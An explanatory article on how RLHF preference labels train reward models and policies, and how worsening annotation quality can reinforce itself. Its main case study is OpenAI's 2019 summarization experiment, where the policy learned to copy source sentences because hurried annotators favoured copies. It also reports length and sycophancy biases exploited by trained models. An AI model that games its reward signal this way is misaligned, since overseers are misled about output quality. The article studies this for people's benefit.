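# How declining annotation quality in RLHF preference data can reinforce itself, and why teams detect it late

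## How do human preference labels become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as clarity or a suitable tone. They pay annotators to compare answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the annotators' choices and gives any answer a numerical score. Developers then train the language model, called the policy in this setting, to produce answers that score highly.

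When annotators' judgments get worse, the reward model learns their errors, and the policy learns to produce answers that score well because of those errors. The annotators must then judge those answers. A decline in annotation quality could therefore reinforce itself, and a team could notice it late because many of the team's measurements come from the same annotators. Few developers publish how their label quality has changed over time, so it is hard to establish how often this happens.

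### From a choice to a score

In an invented example, a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator, and the policy writes two answers. Answer A is two sentences long and gives about four days. Answer B is five tidy bullet points and gives two weeks, which is wrong and could make someone ill. An annotator reads both and picks A, and the record of that choice is a preference label.

Developers ask for comparisons because people can usually tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one. In many interfaces, annotators also rate how much better the chosen answer is. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an RLHF textbook, Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no tie option, but training still reduced each judgment to a binary choice. A slight preference for answer A would therefore count the same in training as choosing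 A because B seemed dangerous.

To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers A to B as

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer A to that prompt, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%.

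The reward model supplies the scores. It is usually a copy of a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Its training consists of adjusting its parameters, $\phi$, to make this loss as small as possible, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

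$D$ is the collection of labels, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose, $y_l$ is the one the annotator rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all labels. Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. A label for A has a loss of 0.31, and a label for B has a loss of 1.31. The label for B also produces a gradient on the score gap that is almost three times as large, because it contradicts the model's prediction.

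Over many similar pairs, the gap between the two answers' reward scores settles where the predicted probability matches the annotators' actual split. If 73% of them choose a short correct answer over a bulleted wrong one, the correct answer ends up about one point ahead. The wrong answer would get the same lead if 73% chose it because it looked thorough, since the loss depends only on which answer they chose, not on their reasons.

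Only the differences between a reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt matter. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero. So if the average score rises after a team refits its reward model, the answers have not necessarily improved.

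The number of comparisons in a dataset can also overstate how many independent judgments it contains. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank four to nine answers at a time for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, all from one person's reading of one prompt. When the team shuffled these pairs and treated them as separate data points, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept all pairs from a prompt together in training.

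### From a score to a policy

With the reward model fixed, the policy $\pi$ trains on the following objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers $y$ that the policy writes to prompts $x$. The second penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the policy as it was before this stage of training. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift. It can be estimated from a sample of the policy's answers by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference.

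According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The solution gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(reward / $\beta$) and divided by $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats this as a generalized form of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward in place of evidence. The algorithms developers run only approximate this solution, but it shows the direction in which training pushes the model.

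In the rice example, suppose the reference model was equally likely to write either answer. A scores one point higher than B because 73% of annotators chose it. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes A about 2.7 times as often as B, which matches the annotators' split. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes A about 22,000 times as often. A weak penalty therefore turns the choice of a modest majority of annotators into an answer the model almost always gives, whether or not the majority was right.

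Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the policy to the labels directly, using direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues derived this method by solving the formula above for the reward. DPO is simpler to run, but it depends on the labels just as much.

### Rounds, and how fast labels reach the policy

In each round, developers collect labels on the current policy's answers, refit the reward model and retrain the policy. They repeat this process because retraining changes the policy's answers. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, warns that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade when answers shift away from those it was trained on. Meta therefore collected new labels on its latest chat models before each new round of tuning. This means that the labels from one round shape the answers annotators see in the next.

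The strength of this feedback loop varies between projects. In InstructGPT, most of the answers that annotators compared came from models trained only on human demonstrations, and a smaller share came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues mixed summaries from the current policy with others from the initial policy, several baselines and human writers. The larger the share of answers from the current policy, the more an earlier round's labels determine what annotators judge.

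Projects also differ in how quickly a label takes effect. In fully online collection, labels feed into training while it runs, as in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a study from OpenAI. A schedule set how many labels the team needed before each training episode, and training paused whenever the annotators fell behind. Over two million episodes, the team retrained the reward model 19 times after the first fit, each time on all the labels collected so far.

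In batched collection, the developer sends out a large set of comparisons, waits for the labels, and then retrains. Stiennon and colleagues switched to batches and worked more closely with annotators, both to improve the quality of their labels. They too trained on the accumulated labels of all batches. A bad batch therefore becomes a smaller share of the training data as new ones arrive, but it stays there until someone removes it.

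Vendors now commonly deliver commercial data in batches. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Teams expect to discard more of the early deliveries than the later ones because of quality problems, and hope the data visibly improves the model by the fourth or fifth week. Batch delivery lets a team inspect the data before any model trains on it, whereas with online collection a faulty label can influence the policy within the same training run.

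### Agreement, gold questions and two kinds of error

What would such an inspection look for? The simplest measure is the agreement rate, which is how often two people, or a person and a reference, choose the same answer. Say two annotators judge the same 100 pairs and agree on 75 of them, a figure in the range that Ouyang and colleagues reported. That sounds high, but two people flipping coins would agree on about 50. Chance-corrected agreement takes this into account. Its best-known form, Cohen's kappa, is

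$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ the rate that chance alone would produce. Here $\kappa = (0.75 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.5$, halfway from coin-flipping to perfect agreement. Now suppose both annotators have a habit of picking the left-hand answer 80% of the time. Chance alone would then produce agreement on 68 pairs ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$), and the same 75 agreements give a kappa of only 0.22.

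Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator picks each side, but it doesn't measure whether the annotators are right. Two annotators who always pick the longer answer agree on every pair, and if the longer answer appears equally often on each side, their kappa is 1, the maximum.

Developers use gold questions to check annotators against trusted answers rather than only against each other. These are comparisons that have a trusted answer and are mixed into the ordinary work. They are harder to write for preferences than for tasks like labeling photographs. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data typically has no "true label", because annotators may legitimately want different things. The finished model's quality is a poor substitute test because it is known only late and reflects the combined work of many people. *Incentivizing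 High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds that differences in taste make it hard to tell a careless annotator from one with unusual preferences, and proposes using a reward model to help select the gold questions.

A label can therefore be wrong only by some stated criterion. A vote for the two-week rice answer is a mistake if the instructions put factual accuracy first, but a vote between two correct answers that differ only in length may be a matter of taste.

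Annotators make two kinds of mistakes. Random errors, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong button, are unrelated to the content of the answers and independent between annotators. Adding annotators reduces the effect of these errors. If each annotator errs at random on 20% of pairs, a majority vote of three is wrong on about 10%, and a vote of five on about 6%.

A shared label error is one that many annotators make in the same direction, such as favoring the bulleted answer because it looks careful. Adding more annotators does not help, because they tend to make the same mistake, and agreement may even be very high. Lambert lists several such tendencies: preferring longer answers and certain formatting, giving too much weight to an answer's opening words, and sycophancy, which means approving of answers that flatter users or echo their beliefs. Biases toward length and formatting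 are relatively easy to detect, but sycophancy is harder to deal with, partly because the people who write labeling instructions often do not think to mention it.

### The place of human labels today

When developers trained the first RLHF models, only people could provide reliable feedback. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 7* that once models of about GPT-4's ability arrived, AI-generated data took over much of this work because it was cheaper and faster to collect. A language model can now pick the better of two answers or grade an answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result. These alternatives don't change how the policy is trained. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that training on human preferences and training on automatically checked answers use the same KL-penalized objective and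 differ only in where the reward comes from.

Human preferences remain useful for questions that have no single correct answer. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives three examples: which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. Professional annotators still produce data for the most popular models. Companies also show ordinary users two answers side by side and record which one they choose, sometimes for training and sometimes only to compare models.

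Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes human labels as noisier than AI labels, which are more consistent but more biased. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but human errors are not all random, and the same book is the source of the shared tendencies listed above. The mix of human and AI labels used to train the newest models is not public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

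## What did the failure look like in OpenAI's 2019 summarization experiment?

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is still the fullest public account of preference labeling going wrong. In it, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI describe using human preferences to train GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. On two summarization tasks, annotators strongly preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones. The researchers disagreed, and suspected that the model had learned to suit a habit of the annotators.

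### Four summaries and a fast turnaround

The team tried four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage of fiction in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. After training on 5,000 comparisons, annotators preferred the trained model to the original 88% and 86% of the time. The failure occurred in the other two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, for which the team collected up to 60,000 labels.

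Freelancers working for Scale AI, a data-labeling company, produced the labels. They picked the best of four summaries of a post or article, which let them compare several candidates after reading the source once. The short instructions described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one as including information that was not in the text. They did not mention copying. The researchers also supplied about 100 of their own comparisons as examples.

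OpenAI collected labels online to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changed, so most of the summaries came from the current policy. According to *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post that accompanied the paper, a label typically came back in about 30 minutes. On about two-thirds of the texts, annotators preferred the resulting policy to one trained only on 60,000 labels of the original model's summaries.

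Scale ran its own quality control by having a few trusted annotators label a large set of comparisons. It used the comparisons on which several of them agreed as gold questions to test the freelancers, and dropped freelancers who did badly. It only sometimes checked against the researchers' labels as well. If the trusted annotators shared a habit, the gold questions would have favored freelancers who had it too.

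### A model that copied

For the final evaluation, the team used 1,024 texts from each dataset and had three annotators vote on each pair of summaries. The model trained on 60,000 labels beat the human-written summary on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. This worried the researchers, who examined the model's summaries and found that it had copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news.

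One sample output in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* is for a long Reddit post by a fan of the musician Emma Blackery. The model skipped the opening remark about YouTube and copied the next few sentences almost word for word. The human-written summary was "Emma music gud yes very love magic". An annotator could reasonably have preferred the copy.

The table below combines results from the paper with sentence counts from OpenAI's blog post. Each cell gives the Reddit figure first and the news figure second. The "main model" started from the original GPT-2 and was trained on 60,000 labels. Supervised models were trained to imitate human-written summaries.

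| Source of the summaries | Sentences copied | Accurate, out of 30 | Annotators preferred the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | – |
| Original GPT-2 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
| Supervised model | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| Supervised model, then 60,000 labels | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| Human writers | 1% / 3% | – | 96% / 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | all | – | 45% / 40% |

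The last row is the strangest because, on both datasets, copying the first three sentences of the text beat the model trained on 60,000 human judgments.

The model copied selectively. Its summaries began with the first three words of the source 28% of the time on Reddit and 78% on news, but almost never when the source opened with a greeting or similar preamble. The researchers called such models "smart copiers", but they couldn't attribute this selectivity to the reward model because the original GPT-2 also skipped preambles.

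### Why did annotators choose the copies?

The researchers offered two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They checked 30 of each model's summaries from each of the two datasets and found that 26 and 29 of the main model's were accurate, compared with six from each dataset for the original GPT-2. The original model occasionally copied text, the copies were accurate, and annotators following their instructions chose them.

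Even careful annotators could therefore have taught the model to copy. To track progress, the team regularly asked annotators to choose among four summaries, two from the current policy and two from the original model, and added their answers to the training data. Once the policy had begun to copy, annotators would usually have been choosing between copied summaries that were true and alternatives that were mostly false.

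But accuracy doesn't explain why annotators so rarely chose the human-written summaries. They preferred the first three sentences of the source on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. In their blog post, the OpenAI researchers wrote that they found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Their second explanation was that annotators wanted to work fast and had settled on the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." Finding a sentence in the source takes seconds, whereas checking a paraphrase requires understanding both texts. If so, annotators were using copying as a shortcut, and their preference for it was a shared label error. The team inferred this from the annotators' choices and put it cautiously in places, writing that some annotators may have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

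Agreement rates offer some support. Two researchers later labeled 100 comparisons that five annotators had each answered. For the Reddit task, the main text of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* puts agreement between researchers and annotators at 46%, but an appendix table gives 38% for that pairing and 46% for pairs of annotators. The table is probably right, since the main text's figure for the cheerful-writing task also matches the table's entry for pairs of annotators. The researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time, while guessing among the four summaries would produce 25% agreement.

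Comparing the two tasks is more informative than the level of agreement. On cheerful writing, annotators agreed with researchers (44%) more often than with one another (38%), as we would expect if both groups had the same standard but annotators made more random errors than researchers. On Reddit summaries, annotators agreed with one another (46%) more often than with researchers (38%), which is consistent with annotators sharing a habit that researchers lacked. This is only a hint, because the figures involving researchers have a margin of error of about five points either way. In addition, all the summaries in this check came from the original GPT-2, which rarely copied from the source text.

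Some of the 84% win rate on news in 2019 probably reflects weak human summaries rather than hasty annotators. Stiennon and colleagues later found that their own, much better trained annotators also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, rating them 6.23 against 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The copied sentences' greater length accounted for most of the gap. The researchers also examined 20 cases in which the annotators had preferred the copied sentences by at least three points. In 13 of them the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The human-written summaries were highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the annotators' judgments were reasonable.

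On Reddit, however, simple copying did poorly with the 2020 annotators, reversing the 97% result from the year before. This comparison is also imperfect, because the 2020 team had removed from its data very short human summaries, which were usually poor. The seven-word summary about Emma Blackery would probably have been among those removed.

Whether the 2019 annotators were "wrong" also depends on their role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles: annotators can extend the designers' judgment to more cases, provide independent evidence about some fact, or decide with their own authority as representatives of the public. OpenAI's researchers compared the annotators' judgments with their own, which fits the first role, so a preference for copies that the researchers disliked counted as an error. Had the annotators represented the public, the researchers'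 disagreement alone would not have made them wrong. But a choice made only to save time would be poor data in any role.

### Why the researchers noticed late

The team listed late detection among the main problems of online data collection. Scale assessed annotators while they worked, so by the time Scale identified a poor annotator, some of that person's labels might already have gone into the reward model. Keeping quality high over a long run was difficult, and the researchers often noticed a drop in data quality only after training had finished, sometimes well after. They gave no figures for the size of these drops.

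The running measure of progress could not have exposed the copying, because it came from the same annotators choosing between the current policy's summaries and the original model's. The final evaluation also relied on Scale's annotators, with the instructions used in training. The researchers called this "perilous." The evaluation showed that the policy had fitted the annotators' choices, but not whether those choices captured what the researchers cared about.

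ROUGE, an independent measure, did give a warning. It is an automatic score that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. The main model scored lower than the supervised model on both Reddit (11.2 against 11.9) and news (28.7 against 31.1), although annotators preferred the main model on 97% of the Reddit texts and 80% of the news texts. A team could easily have dismissed this warning, because researchers already regarded ROUGE as a crude proxy for quality, and doubts about such metrics were a reason for using human preferences.

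The researchers also labeled outputs themselves throughout the project. They trusted their own effort but were uneasy about publishing results in which they had judged their own models, and the accuracy counts are the only such results they included.

In a separate incident, the labels were fine, but a code change reversed the sign of the reward on the cheerful-writing task. Annotators had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model, now rewarded for low ratings, quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and did not notice until training had finished. They suggested letting any annotator stop a run, as workers at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

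### The repair in 2020

Several of the same researchers tried again the following year. In their announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, they acknowledged that their earlier annotators had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers considered average. This time the company hired about 80 contractors, some again through Scale, and paid them by the hour regardless of how many summaries they judged, which removed the financial reason to rush.

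In the new procedure described by Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a small group of annotators before drafting instructions for the rest. New annotators went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Annotators who were too slow or disagreed with the researchers too often were not kept on. The others could raise difficult cases in a shared chat room, during office hours, or on video calls. Labels now arrived in large batches, and the researchers kept comparing the annotators' choices with their own for the rest of the project. The procedure took thousands of hours of annotators' time and a lot of the researchers' time.

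Two of the changes made the copying shortcut harder to use. Annotators had to read each summary without the post and write down their interpretation of it before comparing summaries. The new instructions also ranked accuracy third, behind capturing the essence of the post and being clear. The 2019 Reddit instructions had listed only one fault, which was including information that was not in the text.

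On a subset of comparisons that contained only summaries from one supervised model, annotators now agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). Annotators were therefore about as close to the researchers as the researchers were to each other. Across all the training labels, annotators agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time.

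These percentages are much higher than those from 2019 partly because annotators were now choosing between two summaries instead of four, so guessing gives 50%. After a rough correction for chance, using the kappa formula and assuming that every option is equally likely, agreement between annotators and researchers rose from about 0.17 to 0.54, or 0.46 over all the training labels. The annotators had therefore moved closer to the researchers' standard. The task had probably not become much easier, since agreement between researchers hardly changed, from 0.48 to 0.46.

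The copying went away too. After training on preferences, the larger of the two new models wrote summaries that shared slightly fewer word pairs with their source (46%) than those of the supervised model it started from (49%). The smaller one's summaries shared slightly more (53% against 49%).

The 2019 results suggest that something other than better labels caused the drop in copying. When Ziegler and colleagues started from a supervised model, copying fell to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news, even though the annotators came from the same pool and still preferred the copying model when they compared the two. The 2020 policies all started from supervised models. They were also larger, at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and learned from filtered posts. In *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), a LessWrong discussion of the work, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah listed the supervised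 start, data quality and batching among the main differences. The annotators' extra training and supervision probably explain much of the rise in agreement, but because nobody changed these things one at a time, the two studies don't show that better labels ended the copying.

Another commenter there, nostalgebraist, objected that the people who judged the final models seemed to be the ones who had supplied the training labels, so it was unsurprising that they liked the results. The 2019 team had called this weakness perilous. Stiennon and colleagues had partly addressed it by comparing the annotators' choices in their main evaluation with the researchers' and finding 73% agreement.

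Annotators tended to favor longer summaries, and this shared preference still affected the models. According to OpenAI, the models' summaries grew to the maximum length allowed. Adjusting for length lowered the larger model's win rate against human-written summaries from 70% to 65%. Longer summaries also cover more of a post, so some of this preference may have been justified.

### How much of the loop is visible here?

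In the 2019 experiment, annotators favored copied text, and the reward model learned to score it highly. Training against this reward model raised the share of sentences the summarization model copied on Reddit from 4% to 71%. Annotators who judged the resulting summaries approved of them.

One direct sign shows that the policy's changes affected how annotators judged. In an earlier version of the experiment, annotators rated summaries from 1 to 10, and the team noticed that the scores drifted during training as annotators adjusted to the changing policy's output. This is a mild form of annotator drift. If an annotator becomes stricter with every summary alike, the ratings fall but the order of preference stays the same. The team had also switched from ratings to comparisons by the time of the main experiments.

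Nobody showed that the labels got worse because the policy had changed. The researchers measured agreement only once, on the original model's summaries, so there is no trend to examine. They attributed the drops in quality to the difficulty of supervising fast work over a long period, which could have caused the same drops even if the summaries had never changed. The team could have run an experiment to separate the two causes, since it had also trained a policy on 60,000 labels of the original model's summaries alone. It compared the two policies but published no comparison of the two sets of labels.

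The shortcut may have been self-limiting. When all four summaries are copies, annotators cannot decide by selecting the copy and must use some other criterion. Many of the late comparisons on news must have been like this, since the final policy copied 98% of its sentences there. Those comparisons would have done little to strengthen the preference for copying, but they could not correct it either, because they included hardly any good paraphrases for an annotator to prefer.

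## How good are preference labels, and why can they get worse as labeling grows?

Even in well-run projects, two annotators who compare the same answers disagree about a quarter of the time. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues screened and trained about 40 contractors and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons (±1.5 points). The team also hired a second group from the same vendors, without screening, to see whether people who had supplied no training data would like the models too. This second group agreed with one another more often, on 77.3% of comparisons (±1.3 points).

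Screening probably didn't make the first group worse at labeling. The test selected people who were good at spotting potentially harmful answers and sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. People who notice more may disagree more often. The two figures alone don't show which group gave better labels.

Agreement also depends on how difficult the comparisons are. Stiennon and colleagues reported agreement rates from about 65%, for the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the best annotators on the easiest. The hardest pairs were two summaries from the same trained policy, and the easiest paired a supervised model's summary with a human-written one. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. A team can therefore shift its agreement rate by ten points or more by changing the mix of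 answers it sends for labeling, even if the annotators work exactly as before.

An agreement rate of 72% also doesn't mean that 28% of the labels are wrong. Suppose each annotator picks the better answer with probability $p$ and makes only random errors. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Annotators in the 2020 summarization project agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons. If they were equally accurate and made errors independently, each was right about 83% of the time, and roughly one label in six was wrong. As a rough check, a majority vote of three such annotators should match an equally accurate researcher about 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues measured 77%, up from 72% for a single annotator, so most of the errors look random. However, the calculation treats every pair as equally hard, and it can't detect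 any bias that annotators and researchers shared.

### Suspect labels in public datasets

Other error estimates are much higher. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that searches for mislabeled data, on five public datasets. These include HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early collection of comparisons; HelpSteer, a set of ratings from Nvidia; and SHP, which takes its preferences from Reddit votes.

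| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Flagged as suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Cleanlab flags labels that a classifier's predictions confidently contradict. The user trains the classifier on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. Pan and colleagues estimated the noise rate as the share of samples flagged, but they describe those samples only as potentially noisy.

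A flagged label can be right and the classifier wrong, for instance when an annotator rejected a fluent answer because of a factual error that the classifier cannot detect. Preference data adds another problem, because annotators choose between two answers, while Pan and colleagues' method treats each answer as a separate sample with its own label. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. If an annotator picks the less bad of two poor answers, that answer gets a favorable label that looks like a mistake when the answer is considered alone.

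The table fits this explanation. In the three datasets with low figures, people or AI models graded answers on a scale, such as HelpSteer's helpfulness rating from 0 to 4. The two with high figures record preferences between answers. A classifier that cannot predict the labels will contradict about half of them, so SHP's 48% may mainly show that a single answer contains little information about whether it won. HH-RLHF is further complicated because it combines helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and the same kind of answer can win in one part and lose in the other.

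The 39% figure would also be implausibly high as a rate of random error. By the formula above, two annotators would then agree on only 52% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected from coin flips.

The low figures are no more reassuring. If HelpSteer's annotators all favored long answers, a classifier would learn to predict that preference, and Cleanlab would not flag the labels. The method is therefore better at catching isolated errors than shared ones, and its percentages are weak evidence of how careful the annotators were.

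### Mistakes and differences of taste

Teams can learn more by giving the same pair to several annotators. Most don't, because they could spend the money for each extra label on labeling a new pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison for this reason.

When several annotators vote on the same comparison, developers often reduce their votes to a single winner. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that this makes a 3-to-2 vote count the same in training as a 5-to-0 vote. The two dissenters may have misread an answer or wanted something different from it.

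Their method uses a statistical approach from 1979 to estimate the annotators' reliability and the preferred answers together. It starts from a guess at the preferred answer for each pair. It then estimates how often each annotator votes for the first answer, the second or a tie, given each possible true preference. It uses these estimates to recalculate the preferred answers, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

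The method also measures how strongly the reliable annotators agree, as

$$s = 1 - H, \qquad H = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one of the answers. With five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote gives $s = 1$, a 4-to-1 vote gives 0.28 and a 3-to-2 vote gives 0.03. A final adjustment keeps every comparison's weight in training at one half or more, so contested pairs count for less but don't disappear.

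All this assumes that each pair has one true preference. Huang and colleagues say they mean this as a statistical summary of the votes, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct. The method still gives low reliability scores to careful annotators with unusual tastes as well as to careless ones. It would also penalize the few annotators who avoided an error most others made.

Discussion is a better way to tell mistakes from taste. The researchers on the 2020 summarization project agreed with each other 73% of the time when they worked separately, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Most of their disagreements must have come from things discussion could fix, such as an overlooked detail or an unstated criterion. Some of the increase may have come from researchers deferring to their colleagues, and the pairs they discussed may not have been typical. Still, if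 taste had caused most of the disagreement, more of it should have remained after discussion.

### What changes when thousands of people do the work?

Conversation is also the hardest part of quality control to extend to a large workforce. A one-hour video call with each of the 80 or so contractors on the 2020 project would take a researcher two working weeks. According to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, projects for OpenAI can include more than 10,000 contractors. Calling that many people for an hour each would take one researcher about five years.

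Gold questions scale much better, because a researcher can answer a question once and a vendor can give it to every annotator. But they only check whether annotators give the expected answer. If 3,000 people have misunderstood an instruction that no gold question covers, the researchers will hear about it only if someone has a way to tell them.

Large projects therefore add layers of supervision. In the OpenAI projects that Cox describes, some contractors review the work of others. Reviewers who suspect an annotator of using AI are forbidden to explain why, because the annotator could then hide it better. This is sensible, but it gives honest annotators who fall under suspicion no feedback to learn from. There seem to be no published figures on how agreement changes as a workforce grows, so the harm from losing contact with the researchers can only be inferred from small projects.

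The evidence about pay and time is more direct. The Communications Workers of America, a union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Median pay was $15 an hour. More than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said their employers paid them for that time.

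The survey was run by a union campaigning for better conditions, so it is not a neutral source, and its respondents did many kinds of data work besides comparing answers. But people who rate chatbots have described similar pressure. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, by the sociologist Casilli, reproduces part of a Guardian report about a worker who rated Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic. She had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes.

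A ten-minute limit is enough time to compare two short answers, but two 1,000-word answers take more than eight minutes just to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. An annotator who also wants to verify a claim must skim or go over the limit.

These conditions encourage shortcuts like the one OpenAI's researchers suspected in 2019. People who stop reading early would probably give too much weight to an answer's opening words, one of the tendencies on Lambert's list, though careful readers may do it too. Annotators have little reason to avoid shortcuts if they get the same pay for a quick choice as for a considered one. Hourly pay, which the 2020 project used, doesn't help much if each task has its own deadline.

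Turnover also hurts label quality because it replaces people who have learned the task. *Google AI contractors fired amid work conditions dispute* (HR Grapevine, 2025) reports that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning in August 2025. Many raters in this workforce had advanced degrees. The workers allege that the dismissals were part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. Tangermann's *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* reports that Mercor, which hires contractors for OpenAI and Anthropic, dismissed thousands of data workers the same year, then rehired them for a similar project at much lower pay.

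These reports describe a workforce that repeatedly has to start over, but none of them measured label quality before and after. Lambert's account of data contracts suggests that starting over could lower quality, since teams expect to throw away more of the early batches, while they and the annotators are still working out what the teams want. If a vendor replaces much of its workforce halfway through a contract, the later batches may be no better than the early ones.

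Instructions can change as well, sometimes for good reasons. Ouyang and colleagues told the annotators who labeled InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. For the final evaluations, they told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since these were what the team really cared about. A label that followed the training instructions could therefore be a mistake under the evaluation instructions. Earlier in the project, the team had also asked annotators whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much guesswork about how people would use the answer.

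When a developer trains on all the labels it has ever collected, as the OpenAI summarization teams did, the data mixes choices made under old and new instructions. Vendors' schedules make it harder to pause and fix this. According to Lambert, vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a team often can't postpone collection. An inexperienced team may have to keep buying labels for answers from models it has little confidence in.

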